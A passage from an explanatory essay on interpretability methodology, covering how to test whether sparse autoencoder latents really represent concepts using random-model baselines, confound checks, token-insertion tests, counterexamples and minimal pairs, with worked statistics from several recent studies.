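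Proteins have only about 20 common tokens, and nearly all of them appear in nearly every protein. Zinc fingers, for example, are rich in the amino acid cysteine. Suppose cysteine makes up 15 per cent of the amino acids in zinc fingers but 1.4 per cent of all amino acids, and zinc fingers make up 0.5 per cent of the data. A latent that fires on every cysteine would have a precision of only 0.05 for zinc fingers.

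Simon and Zou measure precision per amino acid but count a whole region as found if the latent fires anywhere in it, which makes high recall easier to reach. One of their latents fires on just two positions in each tyrosine recombinase region, so its recall is 0.011 per amino acid but 1.0 per region. The cysteine latent would also have a recall of 1.0 if every zinc finger contains a cysteine, but its low precision would keep its F1 at about 0.10, far below the threshold of 0.5. To recognise a zinc finger, a model has to combine information from several positions, and random weights do not combine it usefully.

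Board games are similar. In chess, a knight may have reached f3 thirty moves ago and since left or been captured. In Othello, a single move can change the colour of discs all over the board. The latest token therefore gives little information about most squares, and the model must have learned to keep track of them.

Programming languages, place names and many news topics have telltale tokens, so dictionaries trained on random models should match them fairly well. Sarcasm, or an error in otherwise normal code, depends much more on how tokens fit together. The measured gap between trained and random models will therefore depend on the mix of concepts tested, and will be small if most of them have telltale tokens.

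Categories such as "animals" are an intermediate case, because each contains hundreds of tokens. A random model with random embeddings gives those tokens nothing in common. If the random model keeps its trained embeddings, the tokens may lie close together, and a single latent could cover many of them. Nalagatla and colleagues found few or no good detectors for such categories in models with random weights, which is consistent with this.

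The difference between trained and random models depends on the measure as well as the concept. To study a layer's computation rather than its activations, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE on the layer's input and another on its output, then measured how many input latents affect each output latent. The connections were always substantially sparser in trained models than in random ones, even with ordinary SAEs. A random network can pass along information about tokens, but it isn't trained to compute each output from just a few meaningful inputs.

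### Typical latents and best matches

Heap and colleagues scored randomly picked latents rather than searching for the latent that best matched each concept, so their result does not show that a randomly initialized model would match a given concept as well as a trained one.

A sample of 100 latents can also easily miss the ones that matter in a search. Suppose that 1 per cent of the latents in the largest dictionary, or about 2,600, track abstract concepts that no random model would represent. Each of these could be the best match for some concept, but more than a third of samples of 100 would contain none of them, and including one or two would hardly change the average score.

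The opposite error is also possible. If a concept has a telltale token, its best match in a random-model dictionary may score much higher than one would expect from a typical latent. Typical latents and best matches can differ widely, as in the protein study, where hundreds of latents in the random model had a simple interpretation but none matched any of the 433 concepts.

To test a claimed match, researchers have to repeat the search for that concept:

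1. Re-randomize the model, once with its trained embeddings and once without.
2. Train an SAE on each version with the same width, sparsity and amount of text, and retune the other settings if the reconstruction is poor.
3. Run the best-match search with the same labels, pooling and selection set.
4. Score each winner on the same test set as the trained model's winner.

Comparing the two random versions separates what the model learned in its embeddings from what it learned in its other weights. Suppose the best latent for animals has a held-out AUROC of 0.90 in the trained model, 0.85 in the version that keeps the trained embeddings, and 0.60 in the version with random embeddings. Training would then account for most of the match, and the trained embeddings alone would account for 0.25 of the 0.30 that training added.

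Several random models are better than one because the best score varies from one set of random weights to another. Treating them like shuffles in a permutation test would require at least 19 to reach a p-value of 0.05, and each needs its own SAE. With only three or four, researchers can still report the gap between the trained and random models' scores and how much the random scores vary.

Searching the tokens directly takes much less compute than training a dictionary on a random model. For each token in the vocabulary, the researcher records which passages contain it and scores that record against the labels, as if the token were a latent. If "bridge" alone has an F1 of 0.85, a random-model dictionary could probably come close, so a latent with an F1 of 0.86 is poor evidence of learning. The search misses structure that involves several tokens or their positions, so a low score for every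 token does not replace the random-model baseline.

### What a random model is a null for

Researchers disagree about what it means when an SAE finds interpretable latents in a random model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such findings to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for the number of tests, a standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The 2025 paper uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to lack the relevant mechanism, and lists Heap and colleagues' result as an example.

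In both the salmon study and the random language model, the analysis gives a positive result where the mechanism is absent, but the causes differ. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so the match was sampling luck and a correction for multiple tests would remove it. A random language model does receive the text, and its activations depend on which tokens are present, so a latent for "Stark" will keep firing on "Stark" in new passages.

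*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes the easy case, an uncorrected search, from the harder case of effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network. To test for such effects, it repeats an analysis on many random models and calculates a p-value with the same formula as in a permutation test.

In one experiment, linear classifiers predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from the activations of the language model BERT. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model. However, they did not do significantly better at any layer than classifiers trained on 100 random versions of BERT, although the gap tended to grow in later layers. In a second experiment, classifiers predicted each word's part of speech, and they did better on the trained model than on the random versions only in the middle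 layers.

According to the paper, the other layers also contain information about parts of speech. Much of that information is available from the tokens and survives the random layers, so the relevant measure is how much the trained model adds.

A third experiment, on Pythia-160M, kept the trained embeddings and randomized only the layers. The task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location, and this fell to about 38 per cent after the random layers. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, so they had learned something about geography beyond what was in the embeddings. A comparison with guessing would not have separated what the layers had learned from what the embeddings supplied.

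Defenders of SAEs reply that finding input structure in a random model is not an error, because an SAE is meant to describe activations and a random model's activations contain information about tokens. In an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one participant reported that several interpretability researchers considered Heap and colleagues' results valid but partly due to the automated scoring. The participant was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model.

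Heap and colleagues moved some way towards this position. Their first version was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and they wrote in the abstract that trained and random models produce similarly interpretable latents. For the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, they changed the title to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which attributes the problem to the metrics. They now state that they are not claiming SAEs capture no more from trained models than from random ones. Their entropy results and the searches for named concepts support the narrower claim about the metrics.

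Whether a match has to beat a random model depends on what the researcher wants to conclude from it. A researcher who only wants to flag passages about bridges may be able to use a latent that responds to the token "bridge", even if a random model has one too. But if the claim is that the language model has learned to represent bridges, an equally good match in a random model means the score is no evidence for the claim, though it could still be true. A trained model also has to keep track of which token it is reading, so it may have both a latent for the word "bridge" and a less obvious representation of bridges that the search passed over because the latent for the word scored higher.

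## What a match can still get wrong after passing every baseline

A latent can pass every baseline and still track something other than the concept, because none of the baselines separates a concept from the features that usually occur with it. Suppose a researcher searches for a latent that represents reasoning, using 1,000 passages from worked solutions to problems as positives and 1,000 passages of ordinary web text as negatives. The best-matching latent fires on connectives such as "therefore", "hence" and "it follows that". At least one of these appears in 60 per cent of the reasoning passages and 2 per cent of the others, which gives the latent an AUROC of 0.79.

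On new passages from the same two sources, the latent's AUROC is also about 0.79. The best score with shuffled labels is at most about 0.56, and the best random direction might reach 0.65. A random-model dictionary could have a latent for the word "therefore" but not for the whole group. If that word appears in 35 per cent of the reasoning passages and 1 per cent of the others, that latent's AUROC is 0.67. The winning latent beats these baselines because it tracks something real in the text, as the travel-writing latent does in the bridge example, but it is a mistake to call it a reasoning latent.

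The passages fall into four groups:

| | Contains a connective | No connective |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 600 | 400 |
| Other text | 20 | 980 |

A latent for connectives fires on the left column, and a perfect latent for reasoning would fire on the top row. The two would disagree on only 420 of the 2,000 passages. A researcher who suspects that connectives explain a match can compute AUROC within each column, where the connective latent scores 0.5. But the left column has only 20 negatives, so an unrelated latent's AUROC there would vary by about 0.07 in either direction by chance.

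### Predicting the labels without the model

Researchers can also look for confounds before running any search, by testing how well simple properties of the text predict the labels. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, using 1,000 "good" and 1,000 "bad" pieces of reasoning, labelled by the reward each had earned in reinforcement learning. Some latents in an SAE trained on this text separated the two classes clearly.

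A boxed final answer appeared in 99 per cent of the good pieces and 69 per cent of the bad ones, which alone gives an AUROC of 0.65. A classifier that used only length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section had been closed reached 0.70, though with a margin of error of 0.20. A classifier based on word counts reached 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out text.

Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the labels mostly measure whether a solution is complete. The word-count result is weaker evidence for this than the structural result, since good reasoning may also use different words. But the word-count classifier still scored 0.83 after they removed obvious cues such as digits and answer formatting, so deleting the cues a researcher thinks of can leave many others in place.

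### Inserting cues into other text

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether cues alone could activate supposed reasoning latents. They drew positive examples from two collections of step-by-step reasoning, one on hard mathematics problems and one on general questions, and negative examples from general web text. They took 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from each source and recorded each latent's highest activation in each passage.

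Ma and colleagues ranked the latents by Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and kept up to 100 candidates. Each candidate also had to pass a Bonferroni-corrected test and have an AUROC of at least 0.6. There were enough passages that sampling luck can't explain the candidates, but many were still weak matches. When they ranked the latents of one dictionary by AUROC instead, the top 100 had an average AUROC of only 0.67.

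For each candidate, they then ran an insertion test:

1. Find the tokens and short phrases on which the latent has its highest average values in the reasoning text.
2. Insert a few of them into 500 passages of web text, for example three tokens at the start or two short phrases at random positions.
3. Compare the latent's values with those on 500 unaltered web passages, again using Cohen's *d*.
4. Repeat with eight ways of inserting the tokens, and classify the latent by the largest effect.

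They counted any statistically significant effect of 0.2 or more as a response and called an effect of 0.8 or more large. They applied these thresholds to 22 configurations, mostly combinations of a model, a layer and a reasoning collection.

| Models | Configurations | Candidates with a large effect | Candidates with any response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 14 | 23–66% | 45–90% |
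| Llama 3.1 | 2 | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma 2 | 4 | 1–8% | 43–56% |
| Gemma 3, other ranking scores | 2 | 59–65% | 95–96% |

The paper's headline range of 45 to 90 per cent comes from the first row. In those 14 configurations, 74 per cent of the candidates responded and 44 per cent had a large effect. The difference matters because, for normally distributed values, an effect of 0.2 means that a passage with inserted tokens outranks an unaltered one only about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for an effect of 0.8. In the Gemma 2 models, nearly all the responses were below 0.8.

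Taking the largest of eight effects is a small best-match search, but it can't account for these results, because with 500 passages in each group, chance would push fewer than 1 per cent of unaffected latents above 0.2. A more serious concern is that the comparison passages had no inserted tokens. Putting three odd words at the start of a passage was the most effective method for 70 per cent of latents in one configuration, and it might disturb some latents whatever the words are. Inserting unrelated tokens would measure that effect.

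A latent that responds to inserted tokens may still track something besides those tokens. In one Gemma 3 configuration, where 45 per cent of the candidates responded, inserting the tokens raised the candidates' mean value from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for real reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for real reasoning text, so the tokens didn't fully reproduce the effect of that text.

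### Counterexamples for the remaining candidates

Some candidates did not respond to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these per configuration and had the language model Gemini 3 Pro guess what pattern each latent detected. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was non-reasoning text that fitted the pattern. It counted if the latent's activation rose above half its maximum on reasoning text. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that had strongly activated the latent. It counted if the activation fell below one twentieth of that maximum. The process stopped after three successes of each kind or ten rounds.

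One latent fired on first-person accounts with words like "effectively" and "thoroughly", including one about stocking a break room with coffee. It did not fire on a paraphrase of a subtraction problem about stickers. Another latent fired on instructions for wrapping each item separately when packing china.

Gemini classified none of the 248 latents from the 14 main configurations as a genuine reasoning latent, and none of the 126 from the other eight. This is good evidence that the simple label "reasoning" was wrong for many of them, but weaker evidence that no latent tracks reasoning even approximately. A few counterexamples out of dozens of attempts do not give an error rate, and a latent that was right on 95 per cent of natural passages could still fail the procedure. Ma and colleagues did not run it on latents already known to track their concepts, so it is unclear how often a good latent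 would pass.

How to interpret the examples also depends on what counts as reasoning. A plan for packing china involves ordering steps towards a goal, which some readers would call reasoning. Some of the paraphrases summarize a person's conclusions instead of showing the person working through the problem, so a latent for the process of reasoning might correctly be inactive on them.

Ma and colleagues conclude that a difference in activation between reasoning and other text suggests only a hypothesis about what a latent represents. They leave open whether some latents combine a cue with some aspect of reasoning, and whether models represent reasoning across many latents or in a form that no single latent captures. When they amplified three candidate latents in one model, accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 38 per cent to between 14 and 33 per cent, but they don't treat this as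 a reliable test of what the latents represent.

### Why an SAE might prefer the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might pick out cues. They write the activation for a reasoning passage as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where *v*₁ is the direction of the cue and *g* is a random vector spread evenly over *K* other directions, which stands for the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. A penalty of strength λ on the total size of the latents' values reduces each value by λ/2 and sets smaller ones to zero. The cue's value falls only from *a* to *a* − λ/2. The average squared size that survives from the other part is at most

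$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{K}}{2b}$$

Suppose *a* = *b* and λ = 0.2*b*. The cue keeps 90 per cent of its value. At most 48 per cent of the squared size of the rest survives if it is spread over 100 directions, and at most 0.3 per cent if it is spread over 900.

The argument depends on *g* averaging zero, which means that reasoning passages share no direction except the cue's. If they did share another, an SAE could keep it with an equally small sparsity penalty. The model therefore shows how sparsity could favour a cue, but it assumes that the direction researchers are looking for is absent. Ma and colleagues describe the model as a motivation for their experiments.

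A latent can also encode both the cue and the concept. In a toy experiment in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), an SAE recovered five correlated features perfectly when it could use as many latents per input as there were active features. With fewer, its latents mixed the correlated features. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), suppressing latents linked to reasoning in a language model also damaged mathematical notation and answer formatting. This may reflect similar mixing, but suppressing a latent can disrupt a model in other ways too.

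The unit of text may matter as well. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over 32 to 512 tokens instead of on single tokens. One behaviour tested was backtracking, in which a reasoner abandons one approach and tries another. After cues such as "wait" were removed, one of its SAEs still detected 66 per cent of the backtracking, while two token-level SAEs detected less than 5 per cent. This suggests that the activations contain information about backtracking beyond the cue, and that token-level latents may be a poor place to look for it.

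### Testing what an accepted match predicts

Claiming that a latent matches a concept often implies more than a score, such as that the latent helps the model predict the concept. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) measured how often latents that pass a null test also pass a test of such an implication.

The paper trained SAEs on two layers of each of two small Pythia models. It divided 1,200 sequences from Wikipedia articles into three parts: 60 per cent for training the SAE, 20 per cent for assigning a concept to each latent and 20 per cent for testing consequences. The concept was simply the next token most over-represented when the latent fired. The measure of over-representation, called enrichment, was

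$$\frac{P(\text{token} \mid \text{latent fires})}{P(\text{token})}$$

A latent passed if its enrichment was above 4. The paper applied the same test to four nulls at each layer:

- a random direction;
- the decoder direction of the most enriched latent with its entries scrambled;
- that decoder direction with random noise added;
- the latent that fired least often without being dead.

All 16 nulls failed, with enrichments of at most 1.2. The consequence test then took the 150 most enriched latents from each SAE and subtracted each one's contribution from the model's activations. A latent passed if this worsened the prediction of its concept significantly more than other predictions.

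Of the 405 accepted latents that could be evaluated, 45 per cent had the predicted effect, compared with only 0.5 per cent of the controls. The controls were other latents with similar activity but different concepts, tested on the selected latent's concept. Enrichment is therefore informative, but 55 per cent of the evaluated latents lacked the predicted effect.

This is why the paper calls null controls necessary but not sufficient. A test that accepts empty candidates is useless. In the paper's example from physics, a model that reduces every state of a system to zero predicts its own future perfectly, and it passed a standard test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. But rejecting empty candidates does not show that the remaining ones have been interpreted correctly.

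The nulls were also easy to reject, as the paper acknowledges. By Bayes' rule, enrichment can't exceed one divided by the latent's firing rate. Each of the first three nulls fired wherever the activation had a positive component along its direction. If a null fired on half the tokens, its enrichment could not have exceeded 2, even if its direction tracked the concept perfectly. Matching the nulls' firing rates to those of the latents would have made the test harder.

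To check the consequence test, the paper removed directions that should have affected the prediction of the concept. This check worked as intended only in the smaller model, where the test detected 90 per cent of these directions and 40 per cent of the enriched latents. The directions probably had stronger effects than typical latents, so the test may have missed some weaker effects. When the paper instead activated latents where they were normally silent, 65 per cent passed, and 30 per cent passed neither the removal test nor the activation test. A latent can also track a concept accurately without influencing this prediction.

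Of the 600 selected latents, 191 could not be tested because their concept occurred too few times in the final part of the data. For 118 of them, the concept was "send" as part of the name "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in a single article and never in the test articles. Counting all untestable latents as failures would reduce the pass rate to 31 per cent.

The paper's specification was fixed on 1 September 2026 but changed after the first results were seen. The revision introduced the three-way split, redefined the concept as the next token instead of the current one, and changed the standard error, the controls and the method of removing latents. In the first run, 46 per cent of selected latents and 7 per cent of controls passed. The rate for selected latents was similar after the revision, which is reassuring, but the near-zero rate for controls comes from the revised procedure and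 needs an independent replication.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report a label that fails such a test. One of the top 50 latents in their ranking was labeled "AI self-disclaimer", based on the text that activated it most. Strong amplification of the latent eliminated the disclaimers, and moderate amplification produced a contemplative, philosophical voice instead, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent.

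### Negatives that contain the cue

Interventions test what a latent does in the model. To find out what it detects, researchers need examples that contain the cue without the concept, or the concept without the cue. They can, for example, match the negatives to the positives on vocabulary and topic. If 60 per cent of the negatives also contained a connective, the connective latent's AUROC would fall from 0.79 to 0.5.

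A computer can find 600 passages containing words such as "therefore" by searching about 30,000 passages of web text. Someone then has to read them, because people often use "therefore" when they are reasoning, so many of the passages may be positives. Matching also controls only for cues that the researcher has identified.

For a rare concept, the difficulty of finding test passages depends on the cue. Passages that contain the word "bridge" but are not about the structure are easy to find, since the word also refers to a card game and to part of the nose. Passages about bridges that do not use the word are much harder to find. If one passage in 10,000 is about a bridge and a fifth of those do not use the word, finding 50 of them at random would require labelling 2.5 million passages. Near misses are also hard to collect when no keyword identifies them. For a latent that supposedly detects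 deception, they would include honest mistakes and fiction about liars, and an expert might have to judge each one.

### Test sets from another source

A researcher can also choose the latent on one kind of text and test it on another. Suppose connectives appear in 60 per cent of the passages with reasoning in court judgments and 40 per cent of the passages without it. The connective latent's AUROC would fall to 0.60, whereas a latent for reasoning should keep most of its score.

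Comparing Ma and colleagues' two collections is a rough version of this test. At six layers of the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 candidates from the mathematics problems and the top 100 from the general questions shared 11 to 32 latents. Most candidates were therefore specific to one collection, although both searches used the same web text as negatives.

Testing on a new source helps only if the cue behaves differently there. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for latents active in at least four of six languages. The solutions kept the same format across languages, and among the most consistent latents were those for the punctuation before a final answer and for the start of a new step.

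A lower score in the new source is also ambiguous, because the latent may track either a cue or a narrower concept, such as mathematical reasoning. For a rare concept, the researcher has to find and label a second set of positives, and the two sources may not contain the same variety of the concept.

### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two passages that differ in the concept and as little else as possible. For backtracking, both passages might contain "wait", but only one abandons a plan. Another pair could make the same contrast with "wait" in neither passage. The score is the share of pairs in which the latent has a higher value on the passage with the concept. An unrelated latent would score 0.5 on average. For a latent chosen beforehand, 32 correct pairs out of 50 would be significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test.

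Researchers can write the pairs themselves instead of searching millions of passages for a rare concept. But writing each pair takes care, and the changes can introduce new cues. If every negative contains "not", for example, a latent for negation will separate the pairs. A language model can write pairs quickly, but it may repeat the same phrasing in all the positives. Invented passages may also miss the forms the concept takes in real text, so researchers still need some natural positives to estimate recall.

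Minimal pairs are hard to construct for some concepts. Changing one number can make a correct calculation incorrect, but removing the reasoning from a passage usually means rewriting most of it.
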